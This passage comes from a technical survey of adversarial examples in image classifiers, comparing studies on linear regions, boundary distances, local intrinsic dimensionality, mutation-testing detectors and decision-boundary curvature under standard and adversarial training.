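| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |
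| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |

These counts rule out the strictest version of the linearity hypothesis, in which an image and its adversarial sample share a linear region. Different regions could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%, whereas it would have been 100% if the gradient had been zero everywhere beyond the image. A few images with a tiny starting gradient could inflate this average, but a linear approximation is clearly poor over these distances.

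However, FGSM relies on that approximation and still fooled Mądry et al.'s standard-trained CIFAR-10 networks on most images. The gradient at the image evidently points in a useful direction even when it is a poor guide to how the score will change. Many small changes can therefore still add up, even though the network is not close to linear.

The ratios weakly support the complex-region hypothesis. They describe the path from the image to the adversarial sample, and Sotoudeh and Thakur did not compare the surroundings of the two endpoints. In addition, crossing into a new linear region changes only the slope of the scores, so a line can cross hundreds of regions near an almost straight decision boundary.

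Ratios above 1 may have a simpler explanation. FGSM moves the image in a direction in which the output changes quickly, and the inputs to the hidden units probably change quickly along it too. More of those inputs would then cross zero over the same distance, even if the regions are no smaller there than elsewhere. The ratio also doesn't track vulnerability, since on CIFAR-10 it was slightly higher with PGD training than with standard training.

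### Boundary distances in random directions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the decision boundary around images and adversarial samples. From each one, they moved in small steps along a random direction until the predicted class changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. They did this in 1,000 directions for each CIFAR-10 sample and 1,568 for each MNIST sample.

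Warren He and colleagues compared attacks that go different distances past the boundary. The low-confidence CW attack stops as soon as a wrong class scores highest. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, its perturbations averaged 0.8 brightness steps per pixel (as a root mean square), compared with 8 for FGSM. They also designed OptMargin, an attack that must fool the network on both the sample and 19 randomly perturbed copies of it. OptMargin's perturbations averaged 1.1 steps.

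The CW samples were very close to the boundary in most directions, usually with the original class on the other side. This is clear in the results of a defence by Cao and Gong, which classifies 100 noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images for networks with standard training.

| Images | MNIST, single prediction | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, single prediction | CIFAR-10, vote |
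|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| CW, low confidence | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| FGSM | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The boundary must bend around most of the CW samples, because their closeness to it can't explain the results alone. If the boundary were flat, slightly more than half of each sample's noisy copies would stay in the wrong class, so the vote would restore the right answer for at most about half of the samples. It restored the right answer for 95% of them on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Among these measurements, this is the best support for the complex-region hypothesis.

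The bend can be very slight, though. Suppose the wrong class fills a large ball of radius $R$, with the sample just inside its surface, and the noise has length $\rho$. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the noise is parallel to the surface. A step of length $\rho$ parallel to the surface ends about $\rho^2/2R$ outside the ball, because the surface curves away. The part of the noise perpendicular to the surface is typically only $\rho/\sqrt{3072}$, or about $\rho/55$. When $R$ is about $28\rho$, these two distances are equal, and about 84% of the noisy copies end up outside the ball. A boundary that looks almost flat in each direction can therefore surround a sample well enough for the vote to work, without forming a sharp cone.

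FGSM and OptMargin samples lie deeper inside the wrong class, so random noise rarely returns them to the original class. They were still generally closer to a decision boundary than clean images were, but on MNIST no single distance threshold could accurately separate OptMargin samples from clean images.

Around CW samples, most random directions led to the same neighbouring class, while clean images had a more varied set, especially on MNIST. By this measure, the region around a CW sample is simpler than the region around a clean image. FGSM and OptMargin samples were much harder to tell apart from clean images.

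He and colleagues then trained a small network to detect adversarial samples from the boundary distances and neighbouring classes. On the standard-trained CIFAR-10 network, the detector for CW samples missed 3.2% of them and wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean images. The detector for FGSM samples missed 32.9% and wrongly flagged 20.0%. In a small ImageNet test, the FGSM detector's error rates were 41% and 39%, not much better than guessing, while the CW detector made almost no errors.

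Detectors trained on CW samples missed 74% of OptMargin samples on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10. Their success in detecting CW samples mostly reflects where the CW attack stops, so it is weak evidence about adversarial samples in general.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the distances from a sample to nearby normal images instead of to the boundary. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data fill an $m$-dimensional space evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^m$. When $m$ is large, most neighbours within a given radius are therefore near the outer edge of that region, at similar distances from the point.

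With $r_1,\dots,r_k$ as the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5 because their distances are closer together.

A sample can have a high estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) even when the data around it have a simple structure, because the estimate can rise with distance from the data. If four data points lie on a straight line, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a sample at the end of the line, the estimate is 1.7. Moving the sample 4 units away from the line, at right angles to it, changes the distances to 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7 and raises the estimate to 5.9, although the data haven't changed. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals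 Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and finds that the lower bound in particular rises with the size of the perturbation. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* treats the high LID of adversarial samples as support for complex class surfaces, but distance from the data could equally produce it.

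Ma and colleagues computed LID from the activations at every layer of a network and trained a simple classifier on these values to distinguish adversarial samples from normal images and images with random noise. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen adversarial sample above a randomly chosen normal or noisy image. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

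| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| Iterated, stops once it succeeds | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| Iterated, fixed number of steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| CW | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations left local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) almost unchanged at the softmax layer of the CIFAR-10 network. The difference between the groups therefore depends on how far the perturbation moves the activations, not on distance from the data in pixels.

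Closeness to the decision boundary probably contributes to the high estimates for CW samples. At the softmax layer, most clean images have one probability near 1, so each is very close to others in its class. In a low-confidence CW sample, two classes have nearly equal probabilities, so the sample is about equally far from the confident images of both, and these similar distances produce a high estimate.

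This can't explain the high LID of samples from the attack that always took 50 steps, because they probably lie well past the boundary. The detector found these samples more reliably than samples from the version that stopped once it succeeded. Their distance from normal activations is a more likely explanation, so LID may be high for different reasons under different attacks.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether low kernel density, meaning few training images nearby, could be used to detect adversarial samples. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 91.4% for the CW attack but only 64.9% for the one-step attack, so some adversarial samples are not in noticeably sparse regions.

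The LID signal carried over between attacks better than the boundary distances did. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on one-step samples had an AUC of 93.3% on CW samples. Ma and colleagues also ran a CW attack designed to keep LID low, which failed on at least 95.7% of images. But Athalye and colleagues found that high-confidence adversarial samples evade this detector even when the attack isn't designed to evade it. High LID is common among the samples Ma and colleagues tested, but adversarial samples don't necessarily have it.

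### Mutation testing

In software engineering, mutation testing means making small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) made small random changes to a network and counted how often its prediction for a sample changed. In their main experiment, they reversed the sign of the weights of a few randomly chosen units. They produced 500 altered networks for each setting and kept only those with at least 90% of the original accuracy.

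An earlier paper from largely the same group, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), randomly altered the image instead of the network. The table gives the average share of predictions that changed. The results for altered networks come from changing 1% of units on MNIST and 0.3% on CIFAR-10, and those for altered images come from the smallest changes tested. JSMA is an attack that changes a limited number of pixels by large amounts.

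| Samples | Altered network, MNIST | Altered network, CIFAR-10 | Altered image, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Misclassified without an attack | 14.6% | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| FGSM | 47.6% | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| JSMA | 50.8% | 28.7% | 6.9% |
| CW | 12.1% | 19.8% | 10.4% |
| DeepFool | 37.6% | 30.8% | – |

Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the samples' closeness to the decision boundary. Attacks are designed to change the image as little as possible, so their samples end up where a slight shift of the boundary changes the prediction. The flat-boundary calculation shows that this closeness can produce large differences in rates even when the boundary has a simple shape.

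But closeness doesn't fit the MNIST results for altered networks. CW looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its samples should have been among the most sensitive. Instead, they had the lowest rate of any attack, at 12.1%, while FGSM samples, with changes of up to 0.35 per pixel, reached 47.6%. The other three ways of altering the network also gave much higher rates for FGSM than for CW on MNIST.

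Distance from the data better explains the results for these FGSM samples. Wang, Dong and colleagues kept only altered networks that remained accurate on normal test images, so the networks had to agree fairly well on those images, but not on images with large changes to nearly every pixel. When the images were altered instead of the networks, CW samples were the most sensitive, as expected if they lie closest to the decision boundary.

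Wang, Sun and colleagues gave an explanation closer to the pocket hypothesis. They suggested that adversarial samples are sparse among normal ones, so a random change to an adversarial sample will probably produce a normal one. But their MNIST results don't fit very small pockets, because about 90% of the altered copies of CW samples kept the wrong label, and 73% did even with the largest changes they tested.

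Images that the network misclassified without any attack were also highly sensitive to changes in the network. On MNIST they were slightly more sensitive than CW samples, and on CIFAR-10 they were more sensitive than FGSM samples. The method therefore detects doubtful predictions in general. With the main type of change to the network, it caught 90.6% of adversarial and misclassified samples on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 26% of correctly classified images.

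### Adversarially trained and larger networks

Robust training often, but not always, makes a network more linear near images by reducing the number of linear regions there. On CIFAR-10, lines in random directions crossed a median of 3.4 times as many regions in standard networks as in DiffAI networks, and 1.5 times as many as in PGD-trained ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the reduction as up to fivefold, which matches the upper quartile for DiffAI in the FGSM direction. On MNIST, however, the PGD-trained network typically had more regions than the standard one, by about 14% in the FGSM direction and 25% in random directions.

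He et al. found that PGD training moved the decision boundary farther from clean images in random directions on CIFAR-10, but closer on MNIST. Both PGD-trained networks were far more resistant to FGSM than their standard-trained counterparts. Typical distances in random directions are therefore a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because an attacker needs only one direction in which the boundary is close.

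CW samples still had distinctive surroundings when the CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained with PGD. The perturbations had to be nearly five times as large, at 3.8 brightness steps per pixel, but the samples again ended up next to the boundary. The majority vote restored the correct label for 79% of them, and the detector missed only 2.4%. The LID and mutation experiments used only standard-trained networks, so they don't show how adversarial training would affect their results.

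Larger networks have more linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the regions between a black image and CIFAR-10 test images, and found averages of about 2,600 in a small convolutional network, 3,600 in a medium one and 14,100 in a large one. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the average number of regions along a line in a randomly initialised network is proportional to the number of units. In its experiments with fully connected MNIST networks, the number of regions stayed within a small factor of its starting value throughout training.

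A high region count is therefore a poor sign of vulnerability when networks differ in size. Widening an adversarially trained network usually adds regions but often raises robust accuracy. Hanin and Rolnick also found that the distance to the nearest region border was similar for training images, test images and random points, so the regions around natural images were not unusually large or small. They didn't measure this distance for adversarial samples. Ma and colleagues, He and colleagues and both mutation-testing papers didn't vary network size within a single design, so it is unknown whether their signals become stronger or weaker as capacity grows.

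## Decision-boundary curvature before and after adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues drew a robust decision boundary as one that separates squares around the data points, which implies that it bends more than an ordinary boundary. Researchers later measured the curvature of networks' boundaries near images and found that adversarial training reduces it. The drawing could still be right, because a boundary can be flat near every image and bend sharply elsewhere.

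### Principal curvature and its sign

For a CIFAR-10 network, the decision boundary is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, one fewer than the number of input values. To find its curvature at a point $z$ in a direction $v$ along the surface, we slice it with the plane that contains $v$ and the direction perpendicular to the surface. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle that fits it best at $z$. In symbols,

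$$\kappa(z,v)=\frac{v^{\mathsf T}H_F(z)\,v}{\|v\|_2^2\,\|\nabla F(z)\|_2}.$$

Here $F$ is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the image's own class, and $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$.

The principal curvatures are the curvatures in 3,071 directions, chosen one at a time so that each has the largest curvature among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures.

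Curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away from it. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 0.5 centred on the image, every principal curvature would be 2. The curvatures at any point on the boundary change sign when viewed from an adversarial sample just across it.

A sharply curved boundary isn't necessarily easy to reach. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape.

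### Curvature in ReLU networks

The scores of a ReLU network are linear within each region, so $H_F$ is zero there and the boundary consists of flat pieces. Where two pieces meet at an angle, the curvature is undefined. Similarly, a regular polygon with 100 sides is nearly a circle, but its curvature is zero along every side and undefined at each corner, where it turns by 3.6 degrees.

One solution is to compare the gradients at two points a distance $h$ apart. If $h$ spans several linear regions, the change in gradient shows how much the function bends at that scale. The result depends on $h$, so measurements at different scales aren't directly comparable. The other solution is to train a network with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

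### Flat in most directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero. The boundary curved strongly in only a few directions, and on average it bent away from the image.

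Different images largely shared these curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues combined the most curved directions from 100 training images into a 200-dimensional subspace, which has 6.5% of the input dimensions. A random perturbation has about 25% of its length in this subspace, compared with 64% for adversarial perturbations in LeNet and 60% in NiN. In LeNet, random noise inside the subspace caused far more errors than noise outside it.

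The network relies on these directions to classify images. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that moving an image along a positively curved direction pushes it towards a particular class, almost regardless of what the image shows. They concluded that suppressing the network's response to such directions must sacrifice some accuracy. Training therefore could not remove the curvature without making the network less accurate.

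Fawzi and colleagues also used the sign of the mean curvature to detect adversarial samples. The mean curvature was usually positive for DeepFool samples, which lie just past the boundary, and usually negative for clean images. One table in the paper reverses these signs, but the text and the detection algorithm match the signs given here. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet, and the method recovered the original label for 92% of the adversarial samples. Accuracy fell with larger perturbations.

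This agrees with the majority-vote results of Warren He and colleagues, which implied that the boundary bends around low-confidence CW samples. But it doesn't show that adversarial samples lie in an unusually complex region. A clean image and its DeepFool sample are on opposite sides of practically the same boundary point, so the boundary bends equally sharply next to both, and only the sign of the curvature differs.

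Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether each class occupies one connected region or many separate ones. In CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, they took pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class and looked for a path between them that stays in that class. They started with a straight line and, wherever it left the class, moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the process on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images and all 1,000 pairs of an ordinary image and an adversarial sample. This is good evidence against isolated pockets, although they checked only sampled points along each path and could have missed very small gaps.

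### The curvature of the loss

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 before and after 20 more epochs of training on DeepFool samples. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%.

After adversarial training, the decision boundary in the plotted cross-sections was flatter and farther from the image. The numerical measurements concern the loss rather than the boundary. The largest second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, estimated at 100 test images, fell sharply.

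The attack results also suggest that the loss became more linear. Before adversarial training, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and almost zero under PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0% and 56.9%, so FGSM's single step reduced accuracy nearly as much as PGD's 20 steps.

A less curved loss doesn't necessarily mean a flatter boundary. The boundary of a linear classifier is flat, but its logistic loss has a curvature of $\|w\|_2^2/4$ at the boundary, in the direction of $w$. Doubling the weights and bias quadruples this curvature without moving the boundary.

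The curvature of the loss does affect how far away the boundary is. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, and that in the direction of the attack it has slope $g$ and curvature $\nu$. The attacker needs a distance $r$ for which $gr+\tfrac12\nu r^2=c$, so

$$r=\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $g=c=1$, the distance is 1 if the loss is linear, 0.5 if $\nu=4$ and 0.33 if $\nu=12$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for inputs with many dimensions, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. The bounds coincide when the gradient points in the most curved direction. The alignment between the gradient and that direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

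This argument considers a single line from the image to the decision boundary. The boundary is just a point on that line, so the argument explains why adversarial training moves the boundary away from the image but not what shape the boundary has.

### Penalising curvature

Lower curvature might have been only a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have a less curved loss without using adversarial samples. They added a penalty for changes in the gradient near each image,

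$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $z$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1. They applied it for 20 epochs to networks that had already had standard training. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Standard training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
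| WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |

The last column repeats Mądry and colleagues' results for their narrow and wide networks, whose designs differ slightly from the two named in the table. The penalty achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, so reducing the loss curvature seems to make a network more robust. The gap of 4 to 7 points could come from effects that second derivatives don't capture, or from poor settings for the penalty.

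Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. PGD with 100 steps reduced the WideResNet's accuracy only slightly further, to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%.

Size also helped under the curvature penalty, where the WideResNet was 5.1 points more robust than the smaller ResNet-18, although the penalty had twice the weight in the WideResNet. A larger network can therefore have a flatter loss, and the flatter loss may even require the extra capacity.

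### Fifty directions to the boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues directly measured the decision boundaries of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16. Each network had a standard version and a version adversarially trained with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. To measure curvature, they replaced the ReLU with the ELU, which is smooth, and this hardly changed the accuracies.

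For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for many perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close:

1. They looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
2. They searched again, accepting only perturbations perpendicular to the ones already found.
3. They stopped after 50 directions, which they found for every image.

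Each search only approximates the smallest perturbation, so the true distances to the boundary may be smaller than these. The next table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given Euclidean distance, calculated from the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report.

| Distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
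|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the image. In the standard network, the boundary was not much farther from the image in the tenth direction than in the first.

To be close to the image in 50 directions, the boundary must bend around it. If the boundary with another class were flat, only one direction would lead straight to it, and every perpendicular direction would run parallel to it. CIFAR-10 has nine other classes, so flat boundaries would allow at most nine directions if each search were exact.

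The bend can be quite sharp. If the boundary is 0.1 away in one direction and 0.2 away in a perpendicular one, a circle through both points has a radius of 0.25 and a curvature of 4. This is consistent with a negative average curvature over all 3,071 directions. If 50 directions have a curvature of 4, they add up to 200, and the other 3,021 need to average only about −0.07 to outweigh them.

### Between the fifty directions

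Paiton and colleagues also checked the space between the 50 directions, since the boundary might be close along each of them but far away in between. They searched for the boundary along random combinations of the directions. As they included more directions, the distance to the boundary increased smoothly and slowly. In a few cases the boundary was much farther away between the directions than along them. They excluded combinations that would push a pixel outside its valid range, which made up as much as 60% of the samples for the standard network.

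Adversarial samples therefore fill large, continuous parts of the input space rather than tiny, isolated pockets. Random noise still rarely produces them because only about 13% of a random perturbation's length lies in a given 50-dimensional subspace of the CIFAR-10 input space.

### How adversarial training changes the curvature

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, at ten boundary points each. Mean curvature was larger at boundary points between an image and its adversarial samples than at points between two test images. The boundary was also much more curved within the subspace of adversarial directions than within random subspaces.

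These results support the claim that adversarial samples lie where the boundary bends unusually sharply. But the boundary points next to adversarial samples are also closer to an image than the boundary points between two test images are, and the boundary may bend more sharply close to an image whether or not an attack ends there.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, more so near the images. Part of this flattening may come from the greater distance, because enlarging a shape tenfold reduces its curvature to a tenth. Multiplying curvature by distance would remove this effect of scale, but Paiton and colleagues report the two separately.

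Dividing the largest boundary distance anywhere in the subspace by the largest distance along the directions that define the subspace gives a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. This ratio was consistently lower in the adversarially trained network, so its boundary is more even and not simply an enlarged copy of the standard network's.

Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes they reached along the 50 directions. Adversarial training made the mix of these nearby classes more even for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet. More classes can meet around an image even though each piece of boundary is flatter.

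Paiton and colleagues tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres of radius $R$, whose curvature is $1/R$. The error in Poole and colleagues' formula was exactly what one extra zero among the principal curvatures would cause, which hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis omits a normalisation and was sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude. Fawzi and colleagues' paper omits the same normalisation in one formula, so the exact curvatures it reports may be unreliable. However, Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary of standard networks tends to bend away from images on average and is most curved in the directions attackers use.

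### Other measures of complexity

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, argue that adversarial training makes the boundary more complex. They call a boundary complex if it depends on many training examples, and they measure this by looking for a small part of the training set from which a retrained network makes nearly the same predictions. In adversarial training, they reason, each image acts as a ball of images and so has more influence on the boundary. They reject curvature as a measure of complexity because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions and reflects how difficult the task is.

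A decision boundary that depends on more examples doesn't necessarily bend more, so counting the examples that an adversarially trained network needs does not test whether its boundary is more curved. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian case, a robust classifier required far more data than an accurate one, yet its boundary was flat.

Lei and colleagues trained each network design ten times on the same data and measured how often pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 100,000 generated images. Adversarially trained networks disagreed much more than standard ones. Lower accuracy could explain at least part of this, since two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of images, while two that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40%. The result shows that the boundary's position varies more between runs, but does not show that its shape is more complicated.

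Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score based on points from the boundary. They draw lines between training examples of two classes and find where each line crosses the boundary. They then measure how the crossing points spread out in each direction, using the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ from a principal component analysis. With $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_k\lambda_k$ and $n$ input dimensions, the score is

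$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i.$$

The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they spread equally in every direction. Guan and Loew mostly used a local version, with crossing points from neighbouring examples. In their tests, networks with lower scores had higher clean accuracy. Three networks that distinguish cats from dogs had average scores of 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887, and test accuracies of 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3%, respectively.

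The score doesn't reliably measure bending. A flat boundary in 30 dimensions has 29 directions along its surface, and if the crossing points spread equally in all of them, the score is $\log 29/\log 30$, or 0.99. Guan and Loew note that a smooth circle and a lumpy one can score about the same. They didn't test any adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show whether robust boundaries are more complex.

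Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) write in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* that standard training tends to produce simple, thin boundaries that are easy to attack. Thickness is the distance over which the gap between two class probabilities rises from one chosen value to another, such as from 0 to 0.75. With those values, the thickness of a two-class linear classifier is $1.95/\|w\|_2$. Doubling the weights halves the thickness without moving the boundary, so thickness measures how abruptly the probabilities change, not how much the boundary bends. In adversarially trained ResNet-18s, thicker boundaries went with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets.

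### Local and global complexity

The three-point example from the discussion of Mądry and colleagues' experiments shows how a boundary can be flatter near every image yet bend more overall. Class A has points at $(0,0.5)$ and $(4,0.5)$, and class B has one at $(2,0.2)$.

A line with a single 10-degree bend can separate the classes. It rises at 5 degrees to the point $(2,0.4)$, then falls at 5 degrees. If we round off the corner over a length of 0.01, its curvature is about 17. The corner is only 0.2 from the class B point, and the attacker can cause an error by changing each coordinate by about 0.18.

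The robust boundary, the steep line $x_2=12(1-|x_1-2|)$, protects all three points against changes of up to 0.9. It has no curvature near the data. Its only bend is far away, at $(2,12)$, where it turns by about 170 degrees, 17 times the total turn of the non-robust boundary.

The published measurements would not detect this bend, because a straight line from the class B point to either class A point crosses the steep boundary at a place where the boundary is perfectly straight. Paiton and colleagues examined similar crossing points between pairs of test images and found that adversarial training flattened the boundary there as well. Their evidence extends beyond the immediate surroundings of an image, but it covers only individual points, not the total bending of the whole boundary.

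The measurements therefore count against the idea that a robust boundary curves tightly around each image. They don't show whether the boundary bends more in total, as the drawing of squares suggests it does. Sanyal and colleagues showed that even a boundary with more bends doesn't necessarily require more capacity.

### Curvature and fragmentation in larger networks

Large networks can represent very complicated boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues cite a result by Poole and colleagues that the largest principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. But training may not produce boundaries this complicated. The number of linear regions, which also grows with network size, is a poor indicator of the boundary's shape.

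Studies of standard training suggest that medium-sized networks have the most complicated decision boundaries. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and incorrect training labels make it more pronounced. Somepalli and colleagues (2022) measured how fragmented the class regions of a ResNet-18 are at different widths. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, a survey first published in 2021, reports that fragmentation peaked together with the test error. Beyond the peak, wider networks had less fragmented regions.

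This doesn't contradict Fawzi and colleagues' finding of connected regions. Somepalli and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices of the input space, and a region that is connected in the full space can appear as several pieces in a slice.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found a similar pattern in the slope and curvature of the loss around training images. The loss varied sharply in networks just large enough to fit the data and was smooth in much larger ones. They measured this along realistic changes to the images, such as slight changes in colour, so a network that is smooth by this measure can still be easy to attack in other directions.

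The loss can also be smooth around images that a network misclassifies. When Gamba and colleagues gave some training images incorrect labels, large networks confidently predicted those labels throughout large volumes around the images.

If double descent also occurs in adversarial training, test error should peak at a larger network size, because perturbed images are harder to fit than clean ones, as Mądry and colleagues found with a narrow network. A network could therefore be well past the peak for standard training but still below the peak for adversarial training.

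Paiton and colleagues' two adversarially trained networks allow a rough comparison by size. The WideResNet-70-16 has about ten times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and its decision boundary was farther from the images. The curvatures were similar, but Paiton and colleagues measured the larger network's curvature for only ten images, in eight-dimensional subspaces. The two networks also had different training settings, so the difference in distance could come from the settings or from size.
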